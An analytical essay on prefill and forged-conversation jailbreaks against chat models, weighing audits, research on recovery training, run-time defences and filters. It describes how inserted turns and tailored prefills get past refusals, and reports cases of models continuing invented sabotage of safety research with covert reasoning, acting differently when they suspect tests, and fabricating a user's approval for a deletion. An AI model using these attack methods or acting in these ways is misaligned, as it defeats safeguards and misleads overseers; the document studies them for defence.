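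A prefill fixes the tokens where a shallow refusal usually starts. An inserted turn leaves all of them to the model, but it changes the text before the reply, and so it can change the probability of every token in it. Recall the invented model whose chances of refusing at four successive points were 0.95, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. It gave a harmful answer 2.3% of the time, or 45.6% with the first token fixed. Suppose that an inserted turn instead lowers the first chance to 0.50:

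- If the other three stay the same, the model gives a harmful answer 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 22.8% of the time.
- If they fall to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, the figure is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 41.9%.

An inserted turn therefore cannot guarantee a compliant opening, but it can influence the whole reply. In principle it could have more effect than a short prefill, so comparing the two requires measurements.

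### Microsoft's attack on conversation history

Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft described a simple attack of this kind, the Context Compliance Attack, in *Jailbreaking Is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025). The attacker sends a made-up history in which the model has already started to cooperate on a forbidden subject, then asks it to continue. The attack needs no specially optimised wording, and it worked on most of the leading models they tried. Chat services that keep the conversation on their own servers were not exposed in the same way, because their users cannot rewrite what the model wrote.

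Russinovich and Salem proposed two main remedies. A provider can keep the conversation history on its own servers, or it can sign the history cryptographically and reject any request in which the signed text has changed. Neither helps with an open-weight model, since whoever runs it also controls the server.

Storing the conversation prevents forged replies only if developers cannot add their own assistant messages to it, and OpenAI lets them do so. A signature has to cover both the reply and everything before it. Otherwise, a customer could move the model's real agreement to a harmless request below a harmful one. Anthropic's signature on reasoning is tied to the earlier conversation, but a developer can still add an unsigned reply at the end.

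If applied strictly, both remedies would stop everyone from inserting turns, including developers who summarise old messages or move a conversation from one model to another. A provider could use signatures less strictly by accepting unsigned turns and telling the model that it did not write them. Whether that would help depends on how the model uses the information.

### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic uses an automated behavioural audit to measure how its models respond to inserted turns. For the June 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5, it prepared about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Two investigator models each ran a simulated session with the model under test for every description, which made about 2,900 sessions per tested model. One investigator was Mythos 5 itself, and the other was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained only to be helpful, which Anthropic expected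 to be especially good at eliciting misuse. The investigators could write the system prompt and the user's messages, invent tools and their results, insert assistant turns, and go back to try a different approach. Claude Mythos Preview then scored the sessions from 1 to 10 on several dozen measures.

One of these measures, full-turn prefill susceptibility, covers concerning behaviour after the investigator has inserted harmful turns in the tested model's name. Anthropic has published these comparisons:

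| System card | Model | More susceptible than | Less susceptible than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | None named; about level with Sonnet 4.6 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | None named |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 (slightly) | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |

Newer models do not always handle inserted turns better. Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most parts of the audit but got worse on inserted turns, although Anthropic describes the absolute rate as low. Opus 5 did better, and in July Anthropic reported that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company had tested. Later releases may not keep that improvement. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, and it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Those tests do not isolate the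 effect of inserted turns.

It is unclear why Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a draft of the assessment, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. The review listed prefill susceptibility among the regressions and noted that staff had expected some regressions as side effects of decisions that improved the model in other ways, but it did not identify which. Mythos 5 also refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model. There may be a trade-off between avoiding these refusals and resisting prefills, but the published results cannot establish one.

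The scores are useful mainly for ranking models. Anthropic warns that they depend on the mix of scenarios. It also changed the investigator between the two June audits, so the Sonnet 5 results cannot be compared with the earlier Mythos 5 results. By September the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions. In some of these, Anthropic let the investigator prefill the model's thinking as well. Commercial customers cannot do this, so the September scores may overstate what customers could achieve.

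Anthropic gives no figures for how much more powerful a prefill is than an inserted turn. Auditing the same scenarios with both would show how much of the gap the company closed when it withdrew prefill.

Most of these scores come from tests of a model without the misuse classifiers it has in public use. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its production classifiers on in about 440 sessions designed to elicit misuse. Requests fell back to an Opus model in more than half of the conversation transcripts, and Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. A customer who inserts a turn still has to get past these classifiers.

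### When the model suspects a test

An inserted harmful turn can also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In one session, the investigator inserted turns in which Sonnet 5 had gone rogue, and the model wrote in its thinking that this was "obviously a scenario designed to test" whether it would keep complying. Anthropic found some suspicion of being tested in about 6% of the audit's transcripts, generally in the most extreme scenarios.

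A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect this from the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

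A model may resist inserted turns in an audit because the history looks staged, but give in to a more believable one. Some evidence suggests this effect is not large. When Anthropic altered Mythos 5's internal activity to make it less aware of tests, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. An attacker's history may also look just as staged as an investigator's. It would still be unwise to treat a low audit score as a measure of how the model responds to a carefully written forgery.

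### A history of sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used invented histories for a different purpose. It wanted to know whether a model working as an AI research agent would sabotage safety research. In one set of tests the agent started normally. In another, it received a history in which it had already begun the sabotage, and the institute measured how often it carried on. Anthropic published the results in its June card:

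| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and visible output did not match, among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (pre-release version) | 14% | 69% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 0% |

The institute counts a mismatch between reasoning and output as covert behaviour, and measured it only when the invented history included reasoning. The percentages for the other three models must be based on few cases, because those models rarely continued. The 14% is more informative. Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research when it started normally, so the invented history led to the sabotage.

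In its own audit, Anthropic also found Mythos 5 more likely than other recent models to continue misbehaviour it had supposedly begun on its own initiative, but did not consider this "fully novel or actively dangerous". The institute still gives three reasons for concern. A model could start to misbehave in real use, perhaps through a misunderstanding that later becomes clear, and then keep going. One misbehaving copy of a model might spread the behaviour by prefilling others. And a model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it elsewhere, although the institute does not know whether it is.

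These tests bear only partly on customer access, because a developer has little reason to trick an agent into sabotaging the developer's own research. An outsider who can write to the agent's stored history does have a reason, and an end user might too if the app lets users edit the model's replies. The institute tested a narrow range of situations, and every model could tell the tests from real use when asked to. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 1.3% of the continuation runs, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

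Results also depend on which model wrote the history. In another experiment, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut each one just before that action. Different models then continued from there for up to eight actions. In earlier experiments of this kind, models had acted destructively more often when continuing their own sessions, because researchers had selected sessions in which that model went wrong. A test built on one model's sessions can therefore make that model look worse than it is, so Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

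### Noticing inserted text and resisting it

A model might be harder to steer if it recognises that it did not write an earlier turn. Prefill Awareness, in which Wang and colleagues inserted arguments for the answer a model did not prefer, distinguishes detection from resistance. A model detects the insertion if it says, when asked, that someone else wrote the text. It resists if its final answer departs from the inserted text, whether or not it noticed the insertion.

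The researchers tampered with the conversation in three ways. They wrote either reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, about the first 25 words of the visible answer, or a complete earlier reply followed by a user message asking for one final answer. The second is a prefill and the third is an inserted turn, so the study compares the two on the same model, which is rare.

Detection was modest, with Claude Opus 4.5 flagging at most 35% of any kind of insertion.

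Resistance followed a different pattern:

| What the researchers wrote | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but returned to its own answer | All cases where it returned to its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% | 49% |
| First words of the answer | 28% | 12% | 12% to 19% |
| A complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% | About 33% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from the published shares. Opus 4.5 flagged 9% of the complete replies. It followed the text in 4 of those 9 percentage points and returned to its own answer in the other 5. Adding the 28 points where it noticed nothing brings the total to 33. It flagged between 28% and 35% of the prefilled answers, which gives the range.

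Opus 4.5 therefore went back to its own answer about twice as often after an inserted turn as after a prefill, which fits Anthropic's view that a prefill is the more powerful technique. An inserted turn is still far from harmless, because the model gave up a stable preference about two times in three. The ratio can't be assumed to hold for harmful requests. The questions were about matters such as indie games and blockbusters, and safety training gives a model much stronger reasons to refuse a dangerous request than to prefer one kind of game. The user also asked for a final answer, which invited the model to choose again, and an attacker would not do that.

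The two abilities hardly went together. Across eight models, all three kinds of tampering and both directions of argument, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between detection and resistance. They also found that the two respond to different features of the text:

- **Style** mainly affected detection. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, the Anthropic models flagged it much more often, but resistance did not change consistently. Text that imitated the model's own replies was harder to detect.
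- **The position argued for** mainly affected resistance. In every model, text that argued against the model's preference raised the odds of resistance, by a factor of between 6.5 and 32.4.

The second result follows partly from how resistance is measured. A model that keeps its preference counts as resisting when the text opposes that preference and as following when the text agrees with it. This still supports the researchers' interpretation that models often return to a stable habit without identifying who wrote what. If refusals are equally stable, a model could refuse after a forged agreement without detecting the forgery.

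### Clues that mislead the model

Longer and more realistic conversations gave less consistent results. Wang and colleagues asked models about histories in which they had supposedly taken seriously misaligned actions, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. There were no genuine histories of this kind for comparison, so a model that always denied writing anything bad would score just as well.

The researchers also collected 17,835 harmless transcripts, some from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, and others from simulated chats and agent sessions. Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own programming work but close to guessing on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. They found two misleading clues:

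- **Success.** GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had succeeded.
- **Formatting.** The testing software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its judgement, and removing them changed the results substantially.

To remove such differences, the team gave 14 models the same conversations and replaced some of the assistant turns. Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced turns from original ones. Its score of 0.80 means it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. But models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when simply asked to continue, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. In one case, the inserted replies had the assistant boasting about identity theft, and Opus 4.5 wrote that these were not things it would say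 and refused to help.

The study measured only behaviour, so it cannot show whether a model refuses because it recognises a forgery or because it objects to what the forged text contains. Either would be enough to produce the refusal in the identity theft case.

### What authority an earlier reply has

The companies address this problem indirectly, through published rules about whose instructions count. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions by source, placing its own rules above those of developers and users. It gave no authority to assistant messages, tool results or quoted text. The model therefore has no duty to do something just because it agreed to in an earlier reply.

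Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Claude should weigh instructions from Anthropic, developers and users, and treat other material, such as documents and search results, as information. Anthropic also advises Claude to trust a channel according to who can write to it, and never to assume that any channel is fully secure. Developers can write assistant turns, even though these look like something only Claude could have written, so on this advice Claude should trust an assistant turn no more than it trusts the developer.

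Developers can ask directly for anything they have the authority to request. If a request in the system prompt would not be enough to get a dangerous answer, the same developer should gain nothing by inserting a reply in which the model agrees to give it.

Rules about authority can't fully solve the problem, because a forged turn usually works by giving the model a pattern to continue, and a model can follow a pattern without treating it as an instruction. Mythos 5 continued the invented sabotage, which shows how far behaviour can depart from the rule. A model also can't simply ignore its earlier turns. If a user asks it to shorten the second paragraph, it has to work from that paragraph, whoever wrote it.

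### Whether a model should distrust its own history

Models taught to be suspicious of their earlier turns would catch some forgeries, but most of the edits they flagged would come from honest developers. Suppose that out of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 contain harmless edits, such as summaries and corrected mistakes, and 10 contain a forgery meant to get past a refusal. These numbers are invented, but the proportions seem realistic for a service that many agents use. A perfect detector of edits would flag 1,010 conversations, and 99% of them would be harmless, because detecting an edit doesn't reveal why someone made it.

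Real detectors would also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that warning models about possible tampering improved both detection and resistance, but also made them flag more genuine text. In almost every programming session, including most of its own successful ones, Opus 4.6 answered that it had not written the assistant turns. An agent that made this mistake might repeat steps it had finished, or tell an end user that it never wrote the plan they had just approved.

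Suspicion could even make a model less careful. A model that decides its history is fake may also decide that the whole situation is fake and that its actions have no consequences. Anthropic runs a similar test, measuring whether models take dangerous actions once they are convinced they are in a simulation. Mythos 5 did so significantly more often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. In a passage cheema quotes, the constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The same principle makes sense for a history that looks edited.

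It is better for the model to judge each new request on its merits, whatever the earlier turns contain. It can still use those turns as a record of the conversation, but it shouldn't treat an earlier agreement as a reason to agree again. The model then doesn't need to detect edits, and honest edits do no harm. This approach would work less well against a request that is dangerous only in combination with earlier steps, because the model would have to consider the whole conversation.

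Claims of permission need more care. A forged turn can record an approval that nobody gave, and Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. But genuine turns can contain the same error. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. A later step that relied on that turn would have been wrong, even though the model had written the turn itself. For anything destructive or dangerous, the model should look for the approval in the user's own messages.

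## How deeper safety training changes the risk

If a model judged each request on its merits, regardless of any text a customer had put in the model's replies, providers would have much less reason to control that text. They could keep allowing prefill, and honest developers could still use it to fix the output format or continue a reply from an exact point.

The argument for deeper safety training is that it addresses the underlying weakness, whereas a check on the order of messages blocks one way past the first words of a refusal and leaves the model vulnerable to others. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker can get past those words without prefill, for example by sampling replies at varied settings until one happens to begin without a refusal. A model that can recover from a bad start should resist such attacks as well as prefill. It also keeps that protection on every host, including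 those whose servers accept messages in any order.

Researchers have taught small models to recover in this way. There is much less evidence about large commercial models, and some of it is discouraging.

### Training on replies that turn back

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by suppressing only its first few tokens. Qi and colleagues argue that training should also keep the rest unlikely, however much of the answer has already been written.

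Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, which can cut the answer off mid-sentence.

Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

α × E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

- **π(a | b)** is the probability that the model continues text b with text a.
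- **x** is a harmful request, **h≤k** is the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and **r** is a refusal.
- **x′** is a harmless instruction, and **y′** is the original model's own answer to it.
- **E** is the average over the training examples and, in the first term, over random values of k.
- **α** sets how much the harmful examples count compared with the harmless ones. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.2.

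The penalty −log p is zero when the model gives the desired text a probability of 1, about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 at 0.01. The first term is therefore large when a model that has begun a harmful answer is unlikely to switch to refusing. The second term penalises the model for departing from its usual answers to harmless instructions.

In half of the harmful examples k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal from the first word. In the other half, k is a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues applied this training to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had already had safety training, and needed only 256 harmful examples. They then prefilled the start of harmful answers and measured how often the model went on to produce harmful output:

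| Harmful tokens prefilled | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This is a large improvement at every length, although all four lengths are well within the 100 tokens that the training covered. The training also helped against attacks that do not use prefill. On the same benchmark, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an attack that searches for a disruptive string, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for varied sampling. These results support the argument that several attacks exploit the same weakness, though the string search still worked on nearly a fifth of requests.

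Retraining seemed to make the model's answers only slightly worse. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, they won 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

### Much longer openings

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. To make them, they fine-tuned a GPT model to answer any harmful request and took the beginnings of its answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then checked the tested model's next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

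With 500 tokens prefilled, the ordinary version of Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of requests on each of four test sets. A version with recovery training refused 47% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training only moves the point of failure further into the reply.

Someone who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer must already have a source of harmful answers. The 500-token openings used in the tests came from a fine-tuned GPT model that had answered every test request. A long prefill is most useful to someone whose source is weaker than the target model. They could, for example, have an uncensored open-weight model write the easy first part and a stronger closed model finish the hard part. For people without a source of harmful answers, short openings are the more relevant test, and recovery training did well on those.

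Further training can also undo the protection. When Zhang and colleagues trained the recovering version of Gemma on harmless instructions for 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had been more hopeful, because their retrained Llama-2 lost less of its safety than the original when they fine-tuned both on harmless data. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model cannot assume that a recovery rate measured beforehand will last.

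Providers can limit some of this damage by restricting how far fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples with this restriction, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the restriction is strongest on the first five tokens, which a prefill replaces. It is a good defence for a fine-tuning service, but providers have little reason to expect it to preserve the model's ability to recover later in the reply.

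Safety training may also go deeper when it proceeds in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training, in which a model learns to favour one reply over another, with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies. It also made the models more resistant to prefill attacks.

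### More refusals of harmless requests

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) describes a training method meant to make refusal harder to disable. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and blocking that direction disables refusal. The method finds this direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the new direction the model has come to rely on and repeats the training with both blocked. After up to ten rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse, so an attack that suppresses one does not suppress them all.

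This training included no prefilled replies, but it still helped against them. Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters by prefilling the first 5 to 25 tokens of answers that agreed to the request. The training reduced the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%.

Llama3-8B accounts for about four-fifths of the average success rate that remained after training. Its own rate was still between 83.5% and 87.5%, while the other four models averaged about 6%, with three of them at 5.5% or lower. It is unclear why Llama3-8B did so badly, since the same training made it very resistant to attacks through the prompt. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may also need training on prefilled replies.

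They also compared their method with recovery training on six attacks that work through the user's prompt, and on 50 harmless requests that merely sound alarming:

| Model | Attack success: original | Recovery training | Fail-closed training | Harmless requests answered: original | Recovery training | Fail-closed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
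| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 98% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

On the first three models, recovery training stopped most of the attacks but also made the models refuse most of the harmless requests. On Gemma2-9B it had little effect on either. Qwen2.5-14B was the only model on which it substantially reduced successful attacks without increasing refusals of harmless requests. Qi and colleagues measured a small loss of usefulness, but they tested ordinary instructions, which seldom sound dangerous.

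Some developers used prefill to get past unnecessary refusals. If deeper training produces more of these refusals and also makes prefill less effective against them, those developers are worse off, even though the API still accepts their prefills. Fail-closed training mostly avoids this problem, but the comparison somewhat favours it because Coalson and Hong had trained their models on 200 other requests from the same test.

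Recovery examples may work better when combined with other training. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine them with training that makes it harder to remove refusal by editing a model's parameters. They pick a new agreeable opening for each example at every step, so the model trains on a wide range of openings. They also warn that a low harm score can be misleading. A harm classifier counts evasive, off-topic or garbled replies as safe, so a model can appear to resist attacks when training has damaged its ability to answer.

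### Restoring refusal while the model writes

A provider can also check a reply while the model is writing it, without changing the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues do this with the markers that open an assistant turn, the point at which a model normally either refuses or complies. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the server copies the unfinished reply, adds these markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model starts to refuse, the server stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original continues.

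This method needs only the ability to add text, so Zhang and colleagues could test it on Claude Sonnet 4. Without it, the model refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. With the repeated check, it refused more than 95%, even after a 500-token prefill. This is the best available evidence that such a defence can work at commercial scale, although the model dates from May 2025. The other methods described here change a model's parameters or internal activity, so outside researchers can test them only on open-weight models.

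In a second version, a simple classifier reads the model's internal state at the added markers and stops the reply if the state looks harmful, so the server doesn't generate any extra text. On Gemma-2-9B, this stopped at least 99.7% of replies after a 500-token prefill. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply is.

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called J-Anchor, which adjusts the model's internal activity. Just before the first prefilled word, it measures the strength of the model's internal signals for harm and for refusal. If both are near their levels for harmless requests, J-Anchor does nothing. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal based on the stronger of the two. As the model processes the prefill and writes its reply, J-Anchor raises the refusal signal whenever it falls too low.

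Yang and colleagues compared this with both of the earlier methods. The table gives harmful replies after a 500-token prefill, and refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming:

| Model | Measure | No defence | Repeated check | Internal classifier | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful replies | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless requests refused | 7.6% | 40.8% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
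| Gemma-4-E4B | Harmful replies | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Harmless requests refused | 12.0% | 37.6% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmful replies | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 48.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |

J-Anchor stopped nearly all the attacks and caused few extra refusals. Across three test sets, attacks with short agreeable openings succeeded at most 3.8% of the time on three models, and 500-token prefills succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, did worse, with 500-token prefills succeeding 11.5% of the time.

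Zhang and colleagues report that the internal classifier hardly ever stopped a harmless reply, but Yang and colleagues found that it often did so on two of their three models. Yang's team used different models and had to set up Zhang's method themselves, so the classifier may need careful adjustment for each new model.

J-Anchor has a weakness too, because it acts only if the model registers the request as risky. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests much lower scores when their phrasing was unfamiliar, and in Li's tests, prefill was most effective when combined with a disguised request. An attacker who used both prefill and a disguised request might keep J-Anchor from switching on. But removing the requirement that the model register a risk lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 87% to 43%.

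Both teams measured unnecessary refusals only on harmless requests without a prefill. Honest developers who would benefit from open access send harmless requests with one, such as a curly bracket or half of an interrupted program. Before relying on these defences, a provider would need to know how often they break such replies, which would be easy to test. Even a correct refusal is awkward in the middle of a reply, because the developer's program receives half a JSON object followed by a refusal message. Some harmful text may also have reached the user by then, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

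These run-time defences work only if the operator includes them, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave them out. Deeper training stays in the parameters until someone edits or retrains them, which makes it the more useful protection for models that anyone can download.

### What deployed models do

Developers of commercial models may already use some form of recovery training, but they publish little about it. Tests of released models show uneven progress. Struppek and colleagues found stronger safeguards in newer open-weight models such as GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking, but none of these safeguards held against every prefill.

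A provider that tested Qwen3-Next Thinking with only general-purpose openings would have greatly underestimated the risk from attackers who put in more effort. The best general-purpose opening worked on 32% of requests, while one that imitated the model's own way of reasoning about harm worked on 55%. Cutting the reasoning short after the imitation raised the figure to 84%.

Claude Sonnet 4's results also varied widely between tests. It usually failed to refuse after Zhang's 100-token openings, but only 8.3% of Do's probes succeeded. Do's openings were short, while Zhang's contained a substantial part of a harmful answer. The two studies also used different measures, and a reply without a stock refusal phrase can still contain nothing harmful.

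Newer models are not always more resistant. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most respects but handled inserted harmful turns slightly worse. Resistance to prefill might have changed differently, but a provider cannot assume that it improves with a model's general safety.

A provider that wants to offer prefill has to test each new model before granting access, even if the previous one did well. The tests should include prefilled openings of different lengths, and some that imitate the new model's style. If the provider also sells fine-tuning, it should repeat the tests on fine-tuned copies.

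### Filters that read the reply

A misuse classifier, a separate model that checks the conversation for harmful text, gives the provider a second chance to stop a harmful answer. A developer who prefills the main model's reply cannot prefill the classifier's output. The classifier can also recognise harmful text however the reply began, even if the main model has completely failed to refuse.

To work well, the classifier should read the request, the prefilled words and the continuation together. An API that supports prefill usually returns only the continuation, which can look innocent by itself. For example, a list of quantities and temperatures might look like part of a recipe to a classifier that hasn't seen the prefilled opening.

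Zhang and colleagues tested two publicly available classifiers on their 500-token prefills. Llama Guard 4 blocked between 91% and 95% of them, depending on the test set, and IBM's Granite Guardian blocked between 96% and 99.6%. This was a fairly easy test, because each prefill contained 500 tokens of harmful text before the main model added anything. A short prefill followed by a subtly harmful answer would be harder to catch.

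If the provider streams the reply to the customer and checks it only at the end, the customer has already read any harmful part. Checking at intervals mostly solves this but takes more processing time. In Zhang's measurements, an external classifier took nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token reply.

Classifiers also block harmless text. Llama Guard flagged 13% of replies to questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switches to a weaker Opus model if its safeguards detect certain risky subjects. When it was released, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

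Fable 5 gives some idea of how such safeguards work in practice. When Anthropic tested it for misuse with the classifiers on, more than half of the transcripts included a switch to the weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an Anthropic statement that more than 95% of sessions in ordinary use involved no switch. The classifiers therefore seem to react far more often to misuse than to normal work. Neither figure is an error rate, because a transcript without a switch may have contained nothing that needed one, and a switch in ordinary use may have been correct. Customers cannot prefill Fable 5, so the figures also give little evidence of how its classifiers would handle prefilled replies.

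According to Anthropic, the additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 cover high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. A classifier trained on those subjects may not catch a request for help with fraud. For such requests, the provider still depends on the model to refuse or on another filter.

### A decision with invented numbers

A provider can combine these defences in a simple estimate:

expected harmful answers = N × c × m

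N is the number of harmful attempts, c is the chance that the model complies, and m is the chance that the filter misses the answer once the model has written it. The same disguise may fool both the model and the filter, in which case m is higher than the filter's average miss rate.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 harmful attempts a month and that its filter misses 5% of harmful answers. "Closed" means that the API rejects prefills, and "open" means that anyone can use them:

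| Model | Access | Chance the model complies | Harmful answers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deeper training | Closed | 2% | 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Before deeper training | Open | 60% | 10,000 × 0.60 × 0.05 = 300 |
| After deeper training | Closed | 1% | 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 |
| After deeper training | Open | 4% | 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 20 |

Opening prefill access adds 290 harmful answers a month before the training and 15 afterwards. If the provider thinks the benefits to honest developers justify up to 50 more harmful answers a month, it should keep prefill closed before the training and open it afterwards. While access is closed, the training prevents only five harmful answers a month.

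The decision here depends on how likely the model is to comply after a prefill. With the other numbers fixed, the retrained model stays within the limit if that chance is no more than 11%. In real tests, recovery training brought Llama-2's rate down to 4.5% with 40 prefilled tokens, while fail-closed training left Llama3-8B above 83%, so a provider cannot tell whether its own model is within the limit without testing it.

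Other inputs can reverse the decision too:

| Change to the example | Harmful answers that open access adds | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, the filter misses 0.8% instead of 5% | 46 | Yes |
| Before training, only identified customers can prefill, and they make 500 of the attempts | 14.5 | Yes |
| After training, a tailored opening raises compliance to 20% | 95 | No |
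| After training, open access triples the number of attempts | 55 | No |

A much better filter could therefore make up for a model's shallow refusals, but only if it missed fewer than one harmful answer in a hundred. In this example, limiting prefill to identified customers works about as well as the training because it stops most attempts from using a prefill. It also does not depend on how well the next model's safety training works.

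The limit on extra harmful replies should depend on the subject. Fifty more crude phishing emails a month might be tolerable, but even one more reply a year that gives expert help with a biological weapon could be too many.

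## What developers and outside testers lose when prefill is removed

To decide how many extra harmful answers it would tolerate, a provider also has to know what honest customers lose while prefill stays closed. Anthropic thinks they lose little, but its suggested replacements differ a lot in what they guarantee:

| Use of prefill | Suggested replacement | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
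|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format, such as JSON | Structured outputs | The right fields and data types, if the model finishes and does not refuse | Wrong values |
| One label from a list | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only those labels | A label from the list, apart from capital letters | The wrong label, or no call to the tool |
| No introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | Nothing | An occasional introduction, which the developer's program has to remove |
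| Resuming an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply, or a new attempt | Nothing | Repeated or missing text where the two parts meet |
| Getting past an unnecessary refusal | Clearer wording in the user message | Nothing | Another refusal |

Developers who used prefill to get JSON or labels mostly end up with a better substitute, but those who used it to resume replies at an exact point get a clearly worse one.

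### How structured outputs work

The developer specifies the format in a schema that lists the fields and the type of data in each. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the API compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what text may come next. At each step, the software excludes the tokens that would break the grammar and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1.

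Suppose a developer uses a grammar that allows only the labels "billing" and "technical", and the model would otherwise write "billing" with probability 0.5, "technical" with 0.2 and "refund" with 0.3. Excluding "refund" leaves a total of 0.7, so "billing" rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%, and "technical" to 29%.

Unlike a prefill, which fixes only the opening, a grammar constrains the whole reply. In the SmartHome Mini example, a schema with one required text field called "color" would have ruled out the wrong field name and the list. It would still have allowed the model to write "red" for a device that comes in black or white.

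A grammar that forces a reply to start with a curly bracket could also suppress refusals, as a prefill can, because it stops the model from opening with "I cannot". Anthropic avoids this by letting a refusal override the schema. The API then returns a success code and gives "refusal" as the reason the reply ended, but the text may not be JSON. Anthropic advertises the output as "always valid", so a developer could easily forget to check for refusals.

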